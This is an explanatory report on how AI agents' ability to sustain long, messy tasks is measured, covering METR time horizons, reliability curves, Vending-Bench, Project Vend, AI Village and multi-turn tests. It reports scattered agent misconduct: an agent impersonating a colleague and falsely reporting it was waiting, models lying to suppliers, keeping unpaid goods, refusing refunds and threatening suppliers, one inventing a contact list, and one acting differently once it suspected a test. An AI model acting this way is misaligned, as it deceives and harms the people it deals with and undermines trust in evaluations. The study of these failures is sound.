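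Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, but it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon went from four minutes to 15 therefore improved much less than the graph implies. In the new analysis, horizons changed most for the six models between two and 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons were outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

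The overall fit can be good despite a flat stretch like this. *BRIDGE* (2026) also inferred task difficulties from METR's data and found that they closely follow the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Fithian and Nguyen agree that the relationship is strong across the whole suite, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's general ability score without using human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's graph may track software ability well even where the hours it reports are unreliable.

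This matters for long tasks because the data stop at 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily after that. If there is another flat stretch between 40 and 160 hours, a model's time horizon could cross that whole range with very little improvement in ability. If difficulty instead rises faster, real gains could barely change the horizon. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty and considers this problem, along with the choice of tasks, more important than any of the statistical questions.

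### Why 50% success may not be enough

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer with good automated tests can throw away a bad solution and run the agent again. But if the job is to check the legal wording of every price in an advertising campaign, someone has to redo the work to find out which half is right. METR warns that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than X, and that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

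In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple way to estimate how short a task must be for an agent to be that reliable. He assumed that the agent is equally likely to make a mistake that makes it fail in each minute a human would need for the task.

Divide a task of length t into n equal pieces, and let the chance of failure in each piece be λt/n, where λ is the failure rate. The agent has to survive every piece, so it succeeds with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches e^(−λt). The 50% horizon h is the length at which this equals one half, which makes λ equal to ln 2 / h. Substituting that value gives

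P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Setting P(t) to another success rate p and solving for t gives t = h × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon 0.014h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord calculated that if time horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is about 22 months.

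The early data fitted a constant failure rate fairly well. Claude 3.7's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32. But Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Under this distribution, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^((t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. When k is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1 the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clearly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

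For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the choice of curve has these effects (the logistic column uses a slope b of 0.6, as in the previous section's example):

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 77 min | 36 min | 48 min |
| 90% horizon | 36 min | 10 min | 19 min |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 min | 12 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

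The three curves pass through the same 50% point, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. In Hamilton's fits to METR's data, the gap between the last two columns was even wider, with a Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

METR agrees that its tasks can't settle this. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Its entire suite has 228 tasks. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Even 80% horizons are doubtful. The curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very long tasks.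 In METR's March tests, other reasonable curves raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, and Moss thinks the published 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

The falling failure rate could come from mixing tasks an agent can do easily with tasks it can't do at all, rather than from agents becoming more careful as they work. The impossible tasks would then account for most failures at every length, and the agent may be quite reliable on the rest. Fithian and Nguyen found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from METR's curve. People who learn which tasks an agent can do may therefore get much better than 50% reliability from it.

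### From single steps to long tasks

The same arithmetic works for steps instead of minutes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from an agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair mistakes. It completes H steps with probability p^H, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

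An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. At 99.5% the horizon is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the agent can do, though it looks like a trivial gain on a benchmark of single steps. Progress can appear to be slowing on short tests while time horizons grow exponentially.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the model had all the facts and the full plan, only execution could go wrong. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that drop would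 have taken 69 turns.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To find other causes, the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long conversations, but their own earlier errors still led them to make more. This did not happen with models trained to reason before answering. When the task was to add many numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. GPT-5's result implies about one error in every 10,000 steps.

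Sinha and colleagues found that failure rates rose during a task, which seems to contradict Hamilton's results, but the two studies compare different things. Sinha and colleagues followed single runs from start to finish, while Hamilton compared success on tasks of different lengths. Their task also repeated one kind of step and gave no credit for repairing a mistake, whereas METR's agents can run their code, see an error message and fix it. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many possible actions and often several correct plans.

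### Other kinds of work

Nearly all these figures come from software. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the method to other domains. They found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. A model with a one-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds in visual computer use. If both horizons doubled every seven months, computer use would be three to four years behind. The gap may have changed a lot since 2025, but a model's time horizon clearly has to be reported together with the domain it was measured in.

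In some domains, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. Kwa and Cheng found this for video-understanding tasks, and according to Fithian and Nguyen, Mertens and colleagues found it in 2026 for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. METR adds that when OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours involved, didn't predict success either. METR has no explanation for this. In such cases one can still calculate a 50% horizon, but it doesn't separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't.

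A critic of METR's graph, writing in Transformer, doubts that the cross-domain study supports the software trend. The critic argues that many of the study's human times are annotators' guesses, that its tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. If so, agreement between domains would reflect shared errors. This is a fair objection to treating the domains as independent confirmation, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the differences between them, because a shared error is unlikely to make one domain's horizons 100 times shorter than another's.

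*BRIDGE* can avoid most of the guesses. It uses METR's tasks to learn how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes people, then estimates human times for tasks in other benchmarks from models' results on them. These estimates can be checked where human times exist, as they do for the cybersecurity contests in the Cybench benchmark. In a domain without human times, the method has to assume that the relationship is the same as in software, which the video results show isn't always true.

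### Is a month just a very long hour?

Lee argues that work lasting weeks differs in kind from METR's tasks because it connects to other people's work, its goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Such work is also hard to test. METR pays baseliners at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it.

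METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long projects involve working with others. It is also unsure whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because no task in its suite involves back-and-forth with a person.

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on feedback. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work on a 20-day project. If any mistake is fatal and nobody checks, it will finish about one project in a million. If someone can test the work every evening and have the agent redo a bad day, and its failures are random, it will finish in about 40 day-long attempts on average. A month-long task with reliable daily checks is close to a series of day-long ones, so METR's current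 measurements are quite informative about it. Companies' records of delegated work could show how often such checks exist.

People seem to need such checks less than agents do. If Hamilton's curves hold far outside the data, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have about a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task, while an agent with the same horizon would have about a 6% chance. Ord suggests people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, although he notes that mixing strong and weak workers in one group would produce a similar curve. Repairing a mistake also depends on finding it. A software test can reveal a broken function the same evening, but a marketing team that has misjudged its audience may not find out until the advertisements have run.

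## Which tests measure sustained work without using human time?

Human time shows how demanding a task is, but a run can also be long in ways that have little to do with difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven: passes through the agent's loop, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), elapsed time, changes to the outside world, participating agents, and separate sessions. A run that is long by one of these measures can be short by another.

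In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the only things that changed outside the agent were the account name and the misdirected message, which caused the damage.

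Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of a particular run. A task that needs 20 operations can take 80 if the agent keeps failing, so a long record is often a sign that the agent struggled. A company that reports its agent ran for a whole day has shown very little unless it also reports what the agent finished. Wang and colleagues prefer to call a task long when its result depends on keeping track of what has happened, respecting links between steps, or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't give a numerical measure of task length.

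They also studied 95 failed runs. The original error typically came 18% of the way through, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This fits Ord's suggestion that agents are worse than people at repairing earlier mistakes. But the sample has no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes. Claude annotated the runs, most of which lasted at most a few dozen steps.

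### A simulated vending machine

Some researchers have tried to test coherence directly by requiring many easy decisions. The best-known example comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location.

The agent searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. Another model writes their replies overnight, using real information about each supplier. To order, the agent must give the products, quantities, delivery address and account number, and the goods reach its storeroom a few days later. The agent then instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

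A program calculates each day's sales from each product's normal sales volume, reference price and price elasticity, which is how strongly demand falls as the price rises. It then adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it has sold. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

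Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $907. The human baseline is a single run by one person, who ended with $844 after five hours of work covering 67 simulated days. o3-mini gained less per day than the person, about $4.70 compared with $5.10, and finished ahead only because it kept selling for longer, 86 days on average. At the person's pace, a full simulated year would take about 27 hours, which gives a rough conversion to METR's unit. That is less than a working week, even though a model uses around 25 million tokens in a much shorter simulation.

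All the models had runs that failed, usually for the same trivial reason. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent treated the goods as delivered that morning, although they might not arrive until later in the day. The sub-agent then reported that there was nothing to stock. A person could have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay or face "total legal destruction". o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages, which made the run longer without adding any useful work.

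Length was probably not the direct cause of these failures. That Sonnet run lasted only about 18 simulated days. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson also found almost no correlation (0.17) between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Nine averages are not much data, but the logs also support this conclusion, because in them the agents misread a simple situation and couldn't recover. Length still matters indirectly, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to make such a mistake.

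### The second version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores the agent only on its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original *Vending-Bench*.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Each Sol run cost $104, compared with $810 for Astra. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235.

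The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ruined the early runs. They also get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. So among these models, the test now seems to measure trading skill and business judgment more than coherence.

A result can also reflect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model had recognised the test and recalled details of how the original paper modelled demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the published rules include dishonest suppliers, but its behaviour when it thinks the customers are part of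 a test doesn't show how it would run a real business.

The money score doesn't separate honest from dishonest profit either. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, and that Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty, but a model that pays fair refunds still gives up money that others keep.

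This version has no measured human baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result. That figure is a calculation, and a real person might earn much less.

### A real shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real goods and customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs staff restocked it, and Anthropic employees could send Claudius requests over Slack.

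The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. These were errors of judgment it could have made on the first day. The discounts are better evidence about coherence. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Between 31 March and 1 April it also began acting as if it were a real person, promising to deliver goods in a blue blazer, and Anthropic never found out exactly why.

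Anthropic thought better tools would fix many of the problems. Its December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business grew to four machines in three cities. An AI "chief executive" was less helpful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

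Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in overlapping stages, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. No human shopkeeper did the same job for comparison, and people still had to rescue the agents from awkward situations. More coherence wouldn't have helped in one case, when the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids.

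A new test has agents invent their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had three leading models run five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 per business, according to the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. An agent that did nothing would have ranked above all three models. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so profit after three days is a poor measure of sustained work.

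### Weeks in public

The AI Village, which people can watch online, gives agents open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a chat shared with the others. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals from April to December of that year. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours, in sessions of a few hours over one to four weeks.

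The agents could therefore stay on task only by carrying information from one session to the next. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how they leave handoff notes for later versions of themselves, and how an outdated note can mislead every agent that reads it. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents there were repeating themselves. When it later condensed its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

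The early agents, helped by people in the chat, raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. Later, agents without that help recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed, but mistakenly left out a control group. Tekofsky found that models from late 2025 stayed on task much longer than those from the spring, though they often became less effective after doing the obvious things.

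The failures had several causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking the wrong buttons, which is more a problem with controlling a screen than with planning. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents treated it as real and lost more than eight hours. Weaker agents could hold back stronger ones like this, so one model's poor result may be due to another's mistake. The Village has no human baseline and only one copy of each model. Tekofsky calls its results existence proofs, meaning they show what can happen but not how often.

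### Why there is no comparable trend line

Real-world tests are hard to repeat. When AI Village set its charity goal again in 2026, much more capable agents raised only $510, so judging by the money raised would wrongly suggest that AI had got worse. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) explains that most of the earlier donors had been people following along, and that fewer people followed along once the chat was closed to humans and AI fundraisers were no longer a novelty.

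A simulation can stay the same while models change, so scores can be compared over time. Andon Labs fits a trend to Vending-Bench 2, where the record score has risen by $822 a month. A straight line fits the records closely (R² = 0.95), partly because records can't fall and the line leaves out newer models that did worse than older ones. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. If scores grew by a constant percentage instead, they would reach it sooner.

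Even a perfect fit would be hard to interpret, because what an extra $1,000 means depends on the demand curves and supplier behaviour that Andon Labs chose. If Andon Labs doubled every product's normal sales, scores would probably rise without the models improving.

The larger problem is that Vending-Bench sets one task of one length. METR's tasks vary in length, so they show where an agent starts to fail. A final bank balance can't show this, because an agent that trades very well until August and then stops could finish with as much money as one that trades poorly all year. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, criticizes final outcomes for the same reason and points to other tests that also measure progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

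The record is also short, because the two versions of Vending-Bench have different rules and scores, so their results can't form one series. Models too weak to make a profit all score near the bottom. Scores are in money, which has no fixed maximum, and Andon Labs' founders described this to Latent Space as a way to avoid saturation. One vending machine can sell only so much in a year, but if the $63,000 estimate is anywhere near right, the best models have plenty of room to improve.

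## What makes a task chaotic, and can that be scored?

Several difficulties can make a task chaotic, and a task can have some without the others. In chess the goal is exact and both players see the whole board, but an opponent is working against you and one blunder can lose the game. Planning a child's summer, an example from Newman's essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, has nearly the opposite difficulties. The planner has to find out what the child likes, which camps have places and when friends and relatives are free, and then satisfy hundreds of constraints at once. Nobody is working against the planner, who can undo most mistakes until someone pays for a place.

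### The parts of chaos

When a goal is incomplete, the worker has to guess what would count as a good result, and can guess wrong even on a short question. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972 but looked only at buildings completed that year.

Information can also be hidden or scattered. In one of METR's tasks, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface and knew that a file on the same computer explained it. Even the agents that succeeded usually guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. One fix to METR's own software required simple comments in 10 files. The code's maintainers did it in under five minutes, but three models failed all of about 30 attempts. The models knew the programming tools well but seemed to have trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

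Some task environments change even when the worker does nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* includes tasks with a moving pop-up window, which people close easily but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't close reliably. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 44% were hard for agents. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents. Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, as you would expect from a time-horizon view, but their success was less closely related to human time than their step count was.

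Other people or agents also make a task harder because they act at the same time and have their own aims. They may be colleagues whose work has to fit together, or rivals who exploit a weak move.

Mistakes matter more when nobody can reverse them. Very few of METR's tasks punish a single error, partly because successful human attempts at such tasks would cost more to collect.

Finally, feedback may be slow or missing. Kwa and colleagues found that agents without a test or an answer checker often couldn't tell whether they had solved the problem. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when every probe carried a penalty.

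### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Kwa and colleagues turned difficulties like these into a messiness score. They chose 16 factors that they expected to make real work systematically harder than their tasks and to affect how well agents do. Two METR contractors and one researcher labelled whether each factor was present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16.

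The table applies the factors, in simplified wording, to METR's 56-minute data-conversion task and to the marketing campaign. The marks are illustrative and don't come from METR.

| Factor | Present if | Data conversion | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task reflects a real problem that nobody has cut down to an easier one | perhaps | yes |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something irreplaceable, such as a fixed number of guesses | no | yes |
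| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state | no | yes |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak but qualified person would have over a 20% chance of doing lasting damage in the first half of the work | no | perhaps |
| Dynamic environment | Important things change even if the agent does nothing | no | yes |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent caused an effect | no | yes |
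| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all the marking | no | yes |
| Implicit requirements | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the marking checks for this | no | yes |
| Unstated scoring | Missing information about the marking makes the best course of action uncertain | no | yes |
| Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of poor choices | no | perhaps |
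| No means of checking | The agent has no ready-made way to test its answer | no | yes |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others live or manage several processes at once | no | perhaps |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change part of itself or build itself a tool | no | no |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks | no | no |
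| Information seeking | The agent has to gather facts it couldn't be expected to know | yes | yes |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | no | no |

The data conversion scores 1 or 2. Its only clear "yes" is for information seeking, because the agent has to work out the conversion rules from examples. It can also test its program on those examples. The campaign scores between 10 and 13. Its advertising budget is a limited resource, and if sales rise in December, it's hard to tell whether the advertisements or the holidays caused the increase. The mark for irreversible mistakes is debatable because the newcomer can still correct a wrong guess about the audience during the first half of the work, which is mostly planning.

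A sum of yes-or-no labels is easy to understand, but it gives every factor the same weight, so having to improve oneself permanently adds one point, as does having a limited number of guesses. Some factors also overlap. A task with steps that can't be undone may get one point for being hard to reset and another for irreversible mistakes, which are much the same difficulty. Two tasks that score 5 can therefore be chaotic in very different ways, and the total doesn't show which factor made an agent fail.

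### Messier tasks are harder

The average HCAST or RE-Bench task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Long tasks were generally messier, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores, so the effects of length and messiness are easy to confuse. To separate them, Kwa and colleagues used each task's length to predict how often agents would succeed, subtracted that prediction from the actual success rate, and compared the difference with the messiness score.

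On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Agents would therefore be expected to succeed about 32 percentage points less often on a task that scores 6 for messiness than on one that scores 2, if both take people the same time. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not (R² = 0.251).

These figures can't be extended to the marketing campaign. It scores at least 6.8 points above the average task, and on a straight line that difference would lower an agent's success rate by about 55 percentage points. An agent that completes half of the ordinary tasks of that length would then have a success rate below zero. Kwa and colleagues offer the straight line only as a rough way to express the size of the effect, and they have no tasks with scores near the campaign's that could show how the relationship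 curves.

A small experiment shows that making a task messier can slow people down without making it harder for an AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and stopped saying which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. When it wasn't told which report to look in, it searched more widely. The experiment covered only one task and one model.

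### A lower level with the same trend

Kwa and colleagues also divided the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had stopped.

This may seem to conflict with the finding that agents do worse on messy tasks, but it doesn't. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is eight hours on tidy tasks and one hour on messy ones, and both double every four months. A year later they are 64 hours and eight hours. Messy work is still eight times behind, which means that agents reach any given horizon on it three doublings, or 12 months, later. In general,

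delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two horizons)

With a seven-month doubling time, the same eightfold gap would mean a delay of 21 months.

For forecasting, the speed of growth therefore matters much more than the size of a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Starting from half of o1's horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, but if each doubling took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. For a company deciding what to delegate today, the current horizon matters more. A manager with a messy eight-hour job can't use an agent that can only finish messy jobs of up to an hour, however fast it is improving.

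Todd (2026) makes the same distinction in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*. He argues that people who think AI is improving only at work with easily checked answers mistake weaker performance for slow improvement. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, though he allows that progress may be slower than average in a few areas, such as creative writing and research taste.

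Equal gains in percentage points can reflect different growth in horizons. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. Once agents pass nearly all the tidy tasks, their success rate there can't rise much further, so the gap in scores has to shrink as they improve on messy tasks, even if their horizon for messy work is still one-eighth as long.

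### How much the parallel trends can show

The comparison of tasks under an hour is the clearest because it limits the effect of length, but it depends on short, messy tasks, and the suite has very few of them. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it didn't have enough data for some analyses of subsets like these.

The tasks have an average messiness score of 3.2 and a maximum of 8, so the comparison is between very tidy tasks and fairly tidy ones. Agents could improve equally fast on both and still improve more slowly on jobs that score 12. The suite also never requires an agent to negotiate with a colleague or wait for a customer, so the result gives little evidence about how agents handle those parts of chaos. Tests with simulated customers and incomplete requests measure this more directly.

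Kwa and colleagues also warn that their factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected", because they picked ones that seemed likely to cause trouble for the models of the time and expected each to make tasks harder. The measured effect of messiness, 8.1 points per factor, may therefore be too large. It probably applies less well to models released long before or after the study, so it may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

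METR says on its time horizons page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and gives this as one reason why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job. In the January note, one of the study's main authors still defends the long-run growth rate as the most important result.

No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since METR says messiness captures some of what makes real work hard. That would have given readers a more sober picture, but the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the 30% figure reflects both messiness and length. On messy tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points, so it must have reached at least 40%.

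Witkin also rejects the defence that METR's errors affect only the level of its time horizons. An error that grows with task length would also distort the doubling time, and he expects specialists to save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, though he has no timings that show this. The same reasoning applies to chaos. If longer jobs outside the suite are also much more chaotic, the gap between test results and real work could widen as horizons grow.

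There is a plausible reason why it might. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and a program can hand out the rewards when the answers are easy to check. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. METR adds in its January note that companies can train on any task a program can mark, so a benchmark would need more realistic tasks than the companies' own training sets to avoid overstating real performance, which is difficult to achieve. Todd replies that some tasks are more checkable than others, with no sharp divide. He argues that the same training methods work on less checkable tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

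Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, believes the gap is already widening. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI does in their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would be about five doublings behind, or about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated ones. Four months is a short period, and errors in the extrapolation could account for some of the difference. Still, this is evidence of how fast AI is improving at messy work as well as how well it does it, which METR's comparison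 of tidy and fairly tidy tasks couldn't provide.

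## How are vague instructions and live interaction tested?

METR's tasks come with exact instructions and give the agent nobody to talk to, so we need other benchmarks to test vague requests and live interaction. Most of these use a task with a known right answer and change how the agent gets its information, for example by leaving facts out or making the agent get them from a customer.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

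*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems like this one: if Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and two melt every 15 minutes, how long will it take him to have 60? The answer is five hours. Sometimes the model got the whole problem at once. At other times it was first told only that someone wanted to know when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, and a simulated user then revealed at most one more fact per message. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours.

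The researchers did this with about 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and captioning tables. They ran 15 models ten times on each version. Every model did worse on every task when the facts came in pieces, and the average drop was 39% of the original score. GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on Python and from 93% to 46% on database queries, and kept about 62% of its original score over all six tasks. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

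Laban and colleagues then tested whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They define aptitude as a model's score on an instruction in its better runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability as the gap between that score and its score in its worse runs (the 10th percentile). On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in its better runs and from 68 to 24 in its worse ones.

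This way of dividing the drop makes the loss of ability look small almost by definition. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100. The safer conclusion is that models can usually still find the answer when the facts come in pieces, but are much less likely to do so on any given run.

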